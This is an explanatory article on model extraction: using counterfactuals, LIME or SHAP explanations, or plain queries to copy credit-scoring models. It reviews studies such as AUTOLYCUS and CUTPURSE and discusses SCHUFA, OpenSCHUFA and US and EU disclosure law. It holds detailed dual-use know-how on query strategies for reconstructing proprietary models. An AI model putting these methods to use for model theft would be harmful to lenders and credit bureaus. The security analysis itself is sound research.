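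Khouna and colleagues therefore measured fidelity mainly on 3,000 inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. The small box covers 6% of the toy square, so about 180 of the 3,000 would land in it and expose the error. Both kinds of test showed the same trends in their experiments.

Random inputs can miss branches too. A box that covers a tenth of the range of each of five inputs fills 1/100,000 of the space, so 3,000 random inputs have about a 3% chance of hitting it. A perfect score on either test therefore does not prove functional equivalence. The proof comes from the service's replies that the remaining boxes contain no counterfactuals.

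### Would a lender answer these queries?

A refused applicant wants to know what would have led to approval, not whether anyone with an income of 0 to 9 and a debt of 4 to 10 would be approved. Deployed services rarely let users choose such a box. The closest equivalent is a tool that lets applicants rule out changes they can't make. An applicant who says their debt can't fall below 4 has, in effect, set one side of a box.

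The attack also needs explanations for approvals. In the toy example, the copier found the income threshold of 2 by querying an approved applicant (query 2). If the lender gives counterfactuals only for refusals, the copier can prove that a box contains only refusals but not that it contains only approvals.

The attack can use any counterfactual in the box that lies on the decision boundary, not just the closest one. To show this, Khouna and colleagues replaced OCEAN with a simple search that looks through the target's training records for someone in the box who got a different decision, then tries up to 1,000 random points, and finally moves from the point it found towards the query until it reaches the boundary. On the forests, the attack needed at most two more queries on average and was still exact. On Adult, fidelity was just below perfect because the search sometimes found no counterfactual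 in a box that contained one. DiCE was less suitable because it often failed to return any valid counterfactual inside a given box.

A copier with similar records could run this search without explanations, since every step uses only decisions. But each box without a counterfactual would take at least 1,000 ordinary queries. If each counterfactual changed one input, the forest that took 148 counterfactual queries ended up as about 74 such boxes, so it would need about 74,000 ordinary queries. The copier would still have no proof that the random points had missed nothing.

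### Boosted trees and later work

The abstract of *From Counterfactuals to Trees* lists gradient boosting among the models the method covers. In theory this is correct, because a boosted model's score is also constant between thresholds, so its decisions are constant within boxes. OCEAN can also find exact counterfactuals for boosted trees. But the researchers tested only decision trees and random forests, so their experiments don't show how many queries a boosted credit model would take.

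Exact recovery could take an enormous number of queries. The simplest boosted models use trees with one test each, so they are equivalent to banded scorecards. Suppose such a model has ten inputs with ten bands each, worth 0 to 9 points, and the lender approves anyone with at least 45 points. About 432 million combinations of bands give exactly 45 points. No two of these combinations can share a box that contains only approvals, because the box would also contain an applicant with the lower of the two bands on every input, who would have fewer than 45 points. The attack would therefore need at least 432 million queries to recover the rule exactly. A copier who knew that the model was a plain sum and could see exact SHAP values for the score would need only ten queries.

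A surrogate can approximate a tree-based credit model well long before it matches the model exactly. Oksuz and colleagues list a study in which Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactuals to train surrogates of boosted trees and neural networks on computer-security data. These surrogates outperformed ones trained on predictions alone, but the method does not guarantee that a surrogate is equivalent to the original model.

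*Counterfactual Maps*, a later paper by the same researchers, makes it easier for a service to provide the exact counterfactuals that the attack uses. Its method converts a forest into a list of boxes once and then searches an index of them, instead of solving a new optimisation problem for every applicant. For forests of 100 trees, each up to five tests deep, the method found the closest counterfactual in a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds, depending on the data set. One of the five data sets concerned credit risk, but the experiments again used only random forests. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the trees, so large models can also be a problem for the owner.

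Users of this method can set their own penalty for changing each input, including a prohibitive penalty for inputs they can't change. This makes the advice more useful to applicants, but it would also help a copier confine the search. The owner can leave out boxes that describe implausible people. The service would then wrongly report that some boxes contain no counterfactual, and the copier would mislabel parts of them, though few real applicants would fall in those parts.

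## Is the gain due to the explanation or to better-chosen queries?

Researchers who add explanations to an attack often change the method for choosing queries too, so a saving in queries may have little to do with the explanations. In the most thorough test on tabular data, knowing which features mattered most did not, on average, improve one well-known attack. The copier could calculate the other useful part of the explanation without asking the lender. Gradients and counterfactuals have done better in controlled comparisons, probably because they provide numbers that depend on the model itself.

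### Measuring what the explanation adds

Oksuz and colleagues define the marginal leakage of an explanation as

$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}}=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q),$$

where XAI stands for explainable AI. $A$ is the attack, and $M$ measures its success, for example by fidelity. In both terms the copier sees the target's predictions $o$, has the same auxiliary data and other knowledge $K$, and can send $Q$ queries. Only the first term includes the explanations $e$. If a surrogate reaches 90% fidelity after 200 queries with explanations and 84% after 200 without them, the marginal leakage is 6 points. Researchers can also fix the fidelity and count the queries saved.

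Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, 13 of them on model extraction, and found that many do not isolate the effect of the explanations. The attack with explanations may also choose queries in a new way, use a different surrogate architecture, or receive more precise predictions or extra auxiliary data. The comparison between the Tree Reconstruction Attack and PathFinding has this problem because the two attacks search for thresholds in entirely different ways.

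The review gives an example from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a record was in the training data. Liu and colleagues altered the parts of an image that an explanation marked as important and tracked how the target model's confidence fell. This attack worked much better than older ones, but so did a version that chose the parts without an explanation. Some of the improvement therefore came from sending many related queries about the same image.

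Even holding the query budget fixed is difficult, because one request for an explanation can make the server evaluate the model many times. Suppose the server calculates each LIME explanation from 5,000 altered versions of the applicant. A copier who sends 100 requests then gets the results of half a million evaluations, condensed into 100 explanations. A copier who gets only predictions could run LIME independently and produce similar explanations, but would have to send half a million queries. The service's explanations therefore reduce the number of requests by a factor of 5,000 without reducing the number of evaluations.

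Oksuz and colleagues recommend that studies state which of the two they count, and report both where possible. They also recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries, because a final figure alone may not show whether the explanations saved ten queries or millions.

### How AUTOLYCUS uses an explanation

*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) uses LIME and SHAP explanations to decide which inputs to query next. The copier starts with a few seed records for each possible outcome and submits one of them. The service returns the decision and an explanation. The copier picks the most influential features, usually the top three, and creates new inputs that each change one of them. It adds these to the back of a queue and submits the input at the front. A cap on the number of inputs per outcome stops any one outcome from dominating. When the query budget runs out, the copier trains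 a surrogate of the same type as the target on the collected inputs and decisions.

How far the copier moves a feature depends on the explanation. LIME's software sorts each continuous feature into bins before fitting its small linear model, and its explanation includes the edges of the applicant's bin. Suppose the bins for income in the toy example meet at 2.5, 5 and 7.5. For the refused applicant at (4, 3), LIME might report that an income between 2.5 and 5 counts against approval. The copier then tries one income just below 2.5 and one just above 5, leaving debt at 3. SHAP gives no edges, so the copier has to choose the step size, and the researchers suggest about one standard deviation.

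They tested the attack on Adult and on five data sets about irises, crops, breast tumours, nursery-school applications and mushrooms. The targets included logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent once the outcome is known, and k-nearest neighbours gives each input the most common outcome among the training records most similar to it.

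The best results include a surrogate that agreed with a logistic regression on 99.2% of the breast-cancer test cases, using SHAP, five seeds per outcome and 100 queries. On Adult, 1,000 queries gave 99.8% fidelity for a logistic regression and 93.7% for a decision tree. Extracting a decision tree trained on the iris data took ten queries with LIME.

Oksuz and colleagues concluded that AUTOLYCUS needs far fewer queries than attacks without explanations, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* also attributes a significant gain in efficiency to AUTOLYCUS's use of explanations. The evidence for this is weak because the query counts for the older attacks came from other papers, which had different targets. The count of 1,485 for the logistic regression on Adult comes from the attack by Tramèr and colleagues on Amazon's service. That attack used most of its queries to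 locate bands that the target in the AUTOLYCUS experiment did not have.

No query count had been published for the older attack on the breast-cancer model. Oksuz and colleagues guessed that it would need between 644 and 1,485 queries, and on that basis claimed a 6.4-fold saving. In their later review, they accept that nobody can establish a ratio for this data set. If the service returned exact probabilities, 31 queries would be enough to recover a logistic regression with 30 inputs. AUTOLYCUS has a harder task, though, because it uses only the decision and the explanation.

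The study's own baseline was a surrogate trained on the seeds, with no queries, so it shows how much the queries helped but not how much the explanations did. Two other results suggest that variety in the queries matters a good deal. On the Adult logistic regression with LIME, fidelity never rose above 77% when the copier varied only the top-ranked feature of each input, but it reached 95% when the copier varied the top five. When the researchers added random noise to LIME's bin edges as a defence, the attack worked slightly better, which they put down to the inputs becoming more varied.

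### Replacing the ranking with a random choice

Magara and colleagues tested which parts of the explanation AUTOLYCUS needed. They used the same five types of model and the same six data sets, except that handwritten digits replaced irises, which gave 30 combinations. For each combination, they split the data in ten different ways and retrained the target each time. The copier had 1,000 queries, or 100 for the breast-cancer data.

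Magara and colleagues also summarised the results differently. They say the original study trained several surrogates and reported the one that agreed best with the target on the test cases, whereas they reported the average. In their tests, AUTOLYCUS with LIME reached 62.6% fidelity on the breast-cancer logistic regression and 79.5% on the Adult one. The original figures were much higher, at 99.2% and 99.8%, but they came from using SHAP with five seeds per outcome rather than LIME with one.

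Each test changed one thing and left the rest of the attack alone:

| What the copier used | Alternative | Average gain in fidelity (points) | 95% interval | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP ranking | random choice of features | −0.16 | −1.77 to +1.35 | −11.2 to +9.8 |
| LIME ranking | random choice of features | −0.64 | −2.53 to +1.18 | −15.4 to +7.7 |
| LIME bin edges | fixed step from the current value | +6.66 | +2.70 to +11.14 | −10.2 to +40.9 |
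| Service's bin edges | copier's own bin edges | −0.71 | −1.51 to +0.01 | −3.4 to +1.1 |

The last row covers only the 12 combinations in which bin edges had clearly helped.

On average, then, the copier did as well by picking three features at random as by following the explanation. On the mushroom data, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and 6.9 for random forests, but lowered it by 11.2 for logistic regressions. On Adult, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 0 to 2.5 points, while LIME's lowered it by 0.3 to 6. Magara and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which targets would benefit.

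One possible reason is that a copier following a ranking keeps changing the same few features. A surrogate also has to learn how much the fourth and fifth features count, which is difficult if the copier rarely changes them. Choosing features at random eventually covers them all.

### Bin edges the copier can calculate

Using the bin edges raised fidelity on some data, including by 15 to 41 points on the crop data, depending on the model. Across all 30 combinations, the gain remained statistically significant in 12 after correction for multiple testing. Part of the gain may simply come from larger changes to the features. Without the edges, the copier changed a feature by one unit from its current value, while with them it moved the feature one unit beyond the edge of the bin. If income is in dollars, adding one dollar will almost never change a decision, but moving into the next bin might.

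By default, LIME's software places the edges at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its background data without using the model, although Oksuz and colleagues described them as local decision boundaries. In the toy example, the lender's actual cut-off for someone with a debt of 3 is an income of 5.67, but the nearest edge is at 5. Another lender with a different scorecard but the same background data would return the same three edges.

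A copier with similar data can therefore calculate nearly the same edges, and these worked just as well as the service's and required little data. On the crop data, one record per outcome was enough to match the service's edges for the logistic regression and the decision tree. On the breast-cancer data, which have only two outcomes, like credit data, two records per outcome gave a naive Bayes surrogate a gain of 10.9 points, compared with 11.2 from the service's edges.

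LIME also has a setting that uses the target's decisions, by fitting a small decision tree to each feature. Magara and colleagues also tested this setting, giving the copier two records per outcome and the target's decisions on them. The service's edges were up to 3.7 points better in some combinations and up to 2.7 points worse in others.

The copier's own edges were a poorer substitute for the service's when the auxiliary data left out many of the outcomes. When the data covered only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges were better in all eight combinations tested, by 5.4 points on average. The missing seeds had a much larger effect and alone lowered results by about 20 points. Credit decisions have only two outcomes, but a rival whose records cover only prosperous borrowers might have a similar problem with everyone else.

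Marginal leakage depends on what the copier does when there is no explanation. AUTOLYCUS with LIME averaged 76.3% fidelity over the 30 combinations. The same procedure with random features and no bin edges averaged 68.8%, which puts the marginal leakage at 7.5 points. But a copier who can't get explanations can still make its own bin edges. With those and random features, the average was 76.8%, which leaves no marginal leakage. This second comparison is the relevant one for a lender deciding whether to offer explanations, since copiers can adapt.

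### An attack that never asks for an explanation

Magara and colleagues then built a stronger attack, CUTPURSE, from the copier's own bin edges and two established ways of choosing queries. It first mixes and alters the seeds to create new inputs, keeping those that differ most from its existing inputs without being too far from the seeds. Next, it takes pairs of seeds that received different decisions and runs a binary search between a variant of one seed and the other seed. Each search uses eight queries and produces several inputs near the decision boundary. CUTPURSE uses its remaining queries to run AUTOLYCUS's usual procedure with randomly chosen features.

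CUTPURSE averaged 80.1% fidelity, against 76.3% for AUTOLYCUS. The two attacks choose queries differently, so this comparison doesn't measure leakage, but it shows that a copier can more than make up for the lack of LIME explanations. On the four data sets with continuous features, the lead was 6.9 points. Some of that came from a better step size. When the researchers gave AUTOLYCUS whichever of two step rules suited each combination better, the lead fell to 3.3 points.

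None of the six data sets concerns lending. The nearest is Adult, the census data on incomes:

| Target trained on Adult | No explanation or bin edges | AUTOLYCUS with LIME | Copier's own bin edges | CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81.6% | 79.5% | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 87.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 82.8% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Decision tree | 64.4% | 71.0% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
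| Random forest | 81.0% | 79.8% | 83.4% | 87.5% |

LIME's explanations helped with the decision tree but hardly at all with the other models. Using the copier's own edges worked better than AUTOLYCUS in every row, probably because that version also dropped LIME's ranking, which hurt results on Adult.

A surrogate that put everyone in the lower income group would probably score around 81%, as in the earlier experiments on Adult, so all of these surrogates are mediocre. Every query in these tests returned the target's probabilities, and this version of Adult has 11 features, so equation-solving could in principle recover the logistic regression exactly from 12 queries. CUTPURSE used up to 1,000 and reached 86.4%. The study is good evidence about what LIME and SHAP add to one method of choosing queries, but it provides little evidence about how hard it is to copy a scorecard with the best available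 method.

CUTPURSE did worse than AUTOLYCUS on the two data sets with only categorical features, by 2.5 points on average. For k-nearest neighbours on the nursery data, CUTPURSE reached 71.0% and AUTOLYCUS 81.5%. Bin edges are meaningless for a feature such as housing status, because the software has to number the categories in an arbitrary order. This matters for German Credit, which is mostly categorical, but not for Give Me Some Credit, whose features are all numeric.

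Small budgets are another exception. With 100 queries, CUTPURSE fell behind AUTOLYCUS on some targets. It can use up to 40 of those queries on binary searches and 15 on varied inputs, which leaves only 45 for everything else. In the examples that Magara and colleagues report, CUTPURSE was ahead with 250 queries. They did not test neural networks or boosted trees.

### Why SHAP values can reveal a scorecard when their ranking does not

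A copier can work out a linear scorecard from two sets of SHAP values, but only by using the numbers themselves. If the mean income is 6 and the mean debt is 2, an applicant with income 4 and debt 3 has SHAP values of −6 for income and −4 for debt. AUTOLYCUS keeps only the ranking, income first and debt second, and would get the same ranking from −60 and −0.1.

A ranking still contains a little information about the weights, which a copier could extract by finding the point where the order changes. Suppose the copier keeps debt at 3, where its SHAP value is −4, and raises income from 4. Income stays first in the ranking until its SHAP value reaches −4, at an income of 4.67. With debt at 4, the order changes at an income of 3.33. One unit of debt therefore offsets 1.33 units of income, which is the correct ratio. But finding each of these points takes a binary search of about ten queries,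 so the copier needs as many queries as with plain yes-or-no decisions.

The study's rankings bear more directly on American credit decisions than its other parts do, because reason codes are also short ranked lists. The resemblance is rough, since reason codes name the factors that lowered a score, whereas the experiment's rankings ignored whether a feature raised or lowered it. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that such lists would help a copier choose queries.

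### Explanations that pass a controlled test

The evidence that the gain is due to the explanation is strongest for gradients. Milli and colleagues trained the same type of surrogate on images from the same pool, with and without gradients, so the large savings described earlier come from the gradients. Gradients are also harder to replace than LIME's bin edges, because estimating a gradient from predictions takes extra queries, while a copier can choose its own bin edges without any.

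*MEGEX* offers another close comparison, because its attack used the same code and network architectures as the version without explanations. With the same number of queries on CIFAR-10, the surrogate was about 12 points more accurate with gradients. The explanations saved only one in seven queries per training round, far too few to account for the difference. Most of the gain must have come from replacing a rough estimate of the gradient with the exact one.

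Attributions have also helped when the surrogate learned to reproduce them, as in the image experiment by Yan and colleagues, but none of these studies included the same test on credit data. Linear models don't need an experiment because the gain follows from algebra. Extracting a plain scorecard with HELOC's 23 inputs takes 24 queries with probabilities alone, two with exact SHAP values, and one with a gradient.

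Counterfactuals are the only kind of explanation with a controlled result on credit data, the twentyfold saving on Give Me Some Credit. The second labelled example that the copier got with each query can't explain a saving that large, because it only doubled the number of examples. A more serious concern is that the copier without counterfactuals never searched for the boundary. CUTPURSE's binary search finds a point near the boundary in eight queries, while a single counterfactual supplies one immediately. The saving might be considerably smaller when compared with a copier who used such a search.

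## Could a real lender's or credit bureau's model be copied this way?

An outsider who can only apply for loans would struggle to copy a real credit model, because each application has to come from a real person, and nobody can change a real person's borrowing record at will. A credit bureau's business customers have better access, and an employee with a test system may be as free to choose inputs as researchers are. The credit experiments described so far attacked models the researchers had trained themselves, so they show what unrestricted queries can achieve. In 2018, campaigners in Germany tried to reverse-engineer the commercial score of SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. In 2026, SCHUFA published the points behind a new score.

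### Who can send which queries?

Access varies with contracts and systems, but it usually looks something like this:

| Who | What they see | What they can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | one decision, perhaps with reasons, and often their own credit score | their answers on the form |
| Broker or partner lender | decisions on many customers, and those customers' forms | which customers to send, and to which lender |
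| Business customer of a bureau | scores for its own applicants, sometimes with data from their files | which applicants to ask about |
| Insider with a test system | scores for any input | everything |

CRIF, another German credit bureau, returns the score to the company that sent in the customer's details. A company that keeps to the rules can't invent customers to see how their scores differ, because SCHUFA releases information only to a company that has credibly shown a legitimate interest in the specific case, for example because it is about to take on a risk of default. But a large lender still collects scores for thousands of real people, along with what they wrote on their forms, and it could train a surrogate on these pairs without any explanations.

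According to the consultancy blog banking.vision, some companies received historical SCHUFA data, supposedly only for testing, and the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse has been investigating since spring 2025. Consumer advocates worry that the companies might use the data in credit decisions. Such records would also make excellent auxiliary data for anyone copying a model.

An insider who can read the model file doesn't need to extract the model. Extraction matters more for staff or contractors who can run the model but not open it, because a test system will often accept made-up applicants. If the model is a logistic regression on a few dozen inputs and returns exact probabilities, a few dozen queries are enough to copy it.

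### One applicant, one credit file

People have to prove their identity, for example with an electronic identity card, to see their score in a SCHUFA account, so each person can watch only their own file. Huertas notes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the data and scores in the account change at the start of each quarter. Recovering a linear score with twelve weights and a constant takes 13 readings. At one reading a quarter, those readings span three years, and they are enough only if the person's record changes in twelve independent ways during that time.

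Most of the record is outside the person's control. SCHUFA gets its information from more than 10,000 corporate customers, and some of it changes only with time. The age of the oldest bank contract, for example, earns full points only after 20 years. Even correcting an error can be difficult. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). One person wanted SCHUFA to correct the age of their address and learned that they would first have to pay for a certificate of registration.

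An applicant can usually vary only what they enter on the form. Suppose the toy lender takes income from the form but gets debt from a credit bureau. An applicant with a debt of 3 could claim higher and higher incomes until the lender approves at 5.67, although lying on a loan application is usually a crime. The applicant would learn only the cut-off for people with a debt of 3, and would have no way of finding out that someone with a debt of 2 needs an income of only 4.33.

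Applications can also change the record that the copier is testing. For current accounts and credit cards, SCHUFA gives 117 points to people with no inquiries or transactions in the past twelve months, and none to people with three or more. For shops, phone companies and other firms outside banking, it gives 99 points for up to one inquiry, 71 for two, 40 for three and none for four or more. Someone who triggered such an inquiry every two months would lose all 99 points by the fourth, so the later answers would be based on a different record from the earlier ones. SCHUFA counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, which Huertas presents as a concession to people comparing offers.

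### The lender's decision depends on more than the score

According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, a guide for the bank's customers, the bank also checks for fraud and looks at people's credit history with other institutions. Its fraud team assesses flagged applications individually. Someone trying to copy the model who sees only the final decision can't tell which of these checks led to a refusal.

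Suppose the toy lender refuses everyone with a fraud alert. An applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 1 has log-odds of 15, but the lender still refuses them if they have an alert. A copier who doesn't know about the alert would conclude that the model gives such people poor scores. This harms exact methods most, because one misleading answer can send a binary search to the wrong place. A surrogate trained on hundreds of decisions can tolerate a few odd ones. If the copier wants to predict this lender's decisions rather than its scores, they need to copy the extra rules too.

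Real explanations also tend to be coarser than the ones in the experiments. On the toy scorecard, the reason codes "income too low" and "debt too high" apply equally to an applicant at (4, 3) and one at (1, 9), so the copier can't use them for any of the calculations that work with SHAP values or counterfactuals.

Huertas dates SCHUFA's previous generation of scores to 2016 and its replacement to March 2026, so a good copy could have stayed useful for years. Having several versions in use at once is a bigger obstacle than updates, because a copier who gathers scores from different companies may unknowingly mix the outputs of different models.

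### Simulators, eligibility checks and pooled explanations

A score simulator lets people enter hypothetical details without needing a real credit file. SCHUFA launched one in October 2022, but Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, judged it superficial. The consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg says it uses only some of the scoring criteria.

Someone who copies a simplified simulator gets only the simplified model. Suppose the toy lender's simulator asks only for income and assumes that everyone has an average debt of 2. It would then approve anyone with an income of at least 4.33. A perfect copy of it would agree with the real scorecard on 64% of inputs drawn evenly from the square, while refusing everybody would agree on 74%.

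Other tools start from the person's real file. Logan, in *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*, reports that SCHUFA's online account shows how a new loan or a cancelled card might change the score. This gives accurate information about the model, but only for records similar to that person's. Many lenders also offer eligibility checks, which estimate whether an application would succeed. These checks don't lower the person's score, because other lenders can't see them, but they normally look up a real person's file too, so they have a similar limit.

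A copier can get around this limit by pooling explanations from many people, because their records differ. If two refused applicants with different debts each learn what income they would have needed, the two incomes determine the toy lender's whole decision boundary, and neither applicant has to lie or apply twice. Copying a linear model with more inputs would take one refused applicant per input, provided that their records differ enough, the counterfactuals are exact, and the copier can see the records.

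People can also easily pool their points. Suppose a bureau tells people how many points they got for each characteristic on a banded scorecard, but keeps the full table secret. Each person's report reveals the points for one band of every characteristic. A band that contains 1% of the population has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 random reports, so a few thousand volunteers could reveal nearly all of the table.

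### What OpenSCHUFA recovered

OpenSCHUFA was an attempt at pooling on this scale, at a time when SCHUFA gave people far less information. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany launched it in early 2018 to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's algorithms. They encouraged people to request their credit data, which is free, and donate it. By that November, Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) counted more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA and more than 3,000 donations.

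Data journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of the reports, and AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* summarises the results. SCHUFA had rated some people rather negatively even though it held no negative information about them, such as a default. Different versions of the score also differed, in one case by up to 10 per cent, and some companies were still using the older version. Columbia Journalism Review adds that older people, women and people who moved house less often had better scores. These are patterns in the scores, and AlgorithmWatch does not report that anyone reconstructed the formula.

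The contents of the reports were probably a bigger problem than their number. Huertas gives about 250 data attributes for the previous generation of scores, while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, gives about 100 criteria. If the score was a logistic regression with 250 weights, 251 sufficiently varied reports would have been enough in principle. But each report would have had to show every input in the form the model used, along with an exact score from the same version.

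Several signs suggest that the reports fell short of this. Techdirt's *Crowdfunded OpenSCHUFA Project Wants To Reverse-Engineer Germany's Main Credit-Scoring Algorithm* (2018) describes donors sending in the main results, not the full record. The reports were also unstructured, and waackph, in *MA Social bias in scoring*, a page about a master's thesis on the data, recalls that the journalists spent a great deal of time making them usable. SCHUFA sold different scores to different industries, so the reports had to be sorted by score as well as by version. Some of the scores may not have been linear, since SCHUFA lists gradient tree boosting alongside logistic regression among its current methods.

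The journalists stressed that the donors were not representative of the population. This is a smaller problem for extraction than for their other findings, because a formula that fits an unusual group can still be right for everyone if the group covers the whole range of inputs. But the share of donors with unexplained bad scores is a poor guide to the share among Germans in general.

### Owners who publish their weights

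FICO publishes rough weights for five categories of information. Payment history counts for 35% of the score, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and credit mix for 10% each. These percentages are for people in general, and FICO points out that the importance of each category varies from person to person. Nobody could calculate a score from the percentages, because each category covers several characteristics and FICO doesn't give the bands or the points.

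SCHUFA went much further with the score it launched on 17 March 2026. SCHUFA uses twelve criteria, gives points for each, and adds them up to a total between 100 and 999. For every criterion it has published an explanation of the points. These are five of them:

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 (default settled) | 264 (no default) |
| Inquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0 (three or more) | 117 (none) |
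| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 (four or more) | 99 (none or one) |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 (under six months) | 81 (15 years) |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 (under three months) | 69 (20 years) |

The maximums in the table add up to 630, which leaves 369 points for the other seven criteria. Huertas notes that SCHUFA doesn't produce a score for anyone with an unresolved default.

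The details SCHUFA has published include effects that an outsider might easily miss. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card. Someone who gets a first card loses those points for six months, then gets 14, and gains more as the card ages. A surrogate that gave card age a single weight would get the early years wrong. Nobody needs a surrogate for this score, though, because anyone who knows their own data can add up the points.

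SCHUFA calls the reform voluntary, but Huertas reports the view that rulings by the EU's Court of Justice had made more transparency effectively unavoidable. Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*, reports that since 20 November 2026 SCHUFA has also had to disclose what influences its score most. Publishing the points did not reveal SCHUFA's 68 million personal records, so a rival could use the table to score only people whose credit data it already had.

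Many companies still use models that SCHUFA hasn't explained in this way. According to SCHUFA, about 25% of the companies that used its six older industry scores have switched to the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. The rest have until the end of 2028 to switch. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) criticises SCHUFA for selling banks a separate mortgage score with different features and weights, and for offering business customers extra data from a pool of up to 40 features. SCHUFA replies that it never promised to offer only one score.

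The mortgage score may be hard to copy because it is used so little. Hesse reports that lenders query it about 300 times a week. The experiments with neural networks needed several hundred queries, and a lender that sent that many extra would probably stand out.

### Copying a model to audit it, or to estimate one's chances

Auditors could use the same methods as thieves to build an accurate surrogate, then change a person's age, leave the rest of the file alone, and see how the score changes. The OpenSCHUFA journalists could only compare different people, so they couldn't tell whether older people scored better because of age itself or because of other differences, such as longer credit histories. But an auditor's surrogate needs high fidelity for every group, because an error in the copy could look like discrimination by the lender.

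Applicants who want to estimate their chances only need a model that is accurate for files similar to their own. They can calculate the new SCHUFA score themselves, but in complaints that consumer advice centres recorded between March and May 2026, some people still couldn't tell why their score had changed. One person with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts objected to a score of 695. BBVA explains that SCHUFA doesn't store people's income or assets. vzbv warns that these cases don't show how common such problems are.

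Knowing their score also doesn't tell people whether they will get a loan, because each lender sets its own cut-off and adds its own checks. vzbv wants lawmakers to clarify how consumers can find out what a score means for a particular loan or phone contract. If a few dozen applicants shared their scores and one lender's decisions, they could probably estimate its cut-off, even if the lender had explained nothing.

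## What must a lender explain by law, and do trade secrets limit it?

US lenders must give refused applicants a short list of reasons and, in many cases, a credit score. In the EU, people can ask for an understandable account of how an automated decision was made, and the EU's highest court has suggested that telling them what would have changed the result may be enough. Neither US federal law nor EU law requires numerical attributions or exact counterfactuals. Trade secrets can limit the detail of an explanation in the EU, but they can't justify withholding it altogether.

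### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, its notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. According to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, these notices make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants from discrimination. An approval needs no explanation, and the lender can announce it by sending the card or the money.

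The reasons can be very brief. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

The reasons a lender gives must relate to factors the model actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car, just because the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repayment. Sample notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include checklists of common reasons, but ticking the closest one doesn't satisfy the rule if the lender used a different factor.

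Lenders have some freedom in how they choose the reasons. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. On the toy scorecard, each unit of income adds 3 points and each unit of debt subtracts 4. If the average applicant has an income of 5 and a debt of 2, the refused applicant at (4, 3) is 3 points short on income and 4 short on debt, so debt comes first. Apart from their sign, these shortfalls are the applicant's SHAP values. The lender has in effect calculated a complete feature attribution but sends only the names of the features.

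Another accepted method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. If their average income is 5 and their average debt is 2.5, the applicant is 3 points short on income and 2 short on debt, so income comes first.

A copier who doesn't know the method can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the lender uses the second method and so gives only one reason, "income". The applicant is one unit worse than the overall average on both inputs, so a copier who assumes the first method would wrongly infer that a unit of income counts for more than a unit of debt. A copier who has the right method and the right averages does learn something about the weights. If a model has 20 factors and the lender reports the four largest shortfalls, each of the four exceeds each of the other sixteen, which gives 64 inequalities that narrow down the weights but don't determine them.

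The notices are more useful for learning what goes into the decision. Over many refusals, they reveal which inputs the model scores and some of the lender's extra checks. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, it must give bankruptcy as the reason, and a copier can leave that refusal out of the surrogate's training data. If a loan officer reviews the applications that pass the scoring stage, the reasons for a refusal must come from whichever stage the application failed.

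A lender may also have to give reasons after some eligibility checks. If it evaluates someone's details and tells them it would not approve a loan, that legally counts as refusing an application, even if the person only asked whether they would qualify.

### The credit score reveals more than the reasons

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires lenders to disclose credit scores to many people. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, a lender that refuses someone at least partly because of a credit report must disclose any credit score it used, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the score. People approved for credit on materially worse terms than many other customers generally receive the same information.

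The law limits the key factors to four, listed in order of importance, but the number of recent inquiries must appear as a fifth if it also affected the score. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, people can request a score and its key factors from a credit bureau for a reasonable fee without applying for a loan. Mortgage lenders must give applicants the score and factors, but they don't have to explain them. The key factors don't replace the reasons ECOA requires, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision.

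The score is more useful to a copier than either list. Someone refused because of a credit report can also get a free copy of that report, and the bureau must disclose everything in the person's file, so that person can have both the model's raw inputs and its output. If the toy lender reported its log-odds as the score, a copier could normally work out both weights and the intercept from the notices and records of three refused applicants. The copier would still have to find the cut-off, which neither law requires the lender to disclose.

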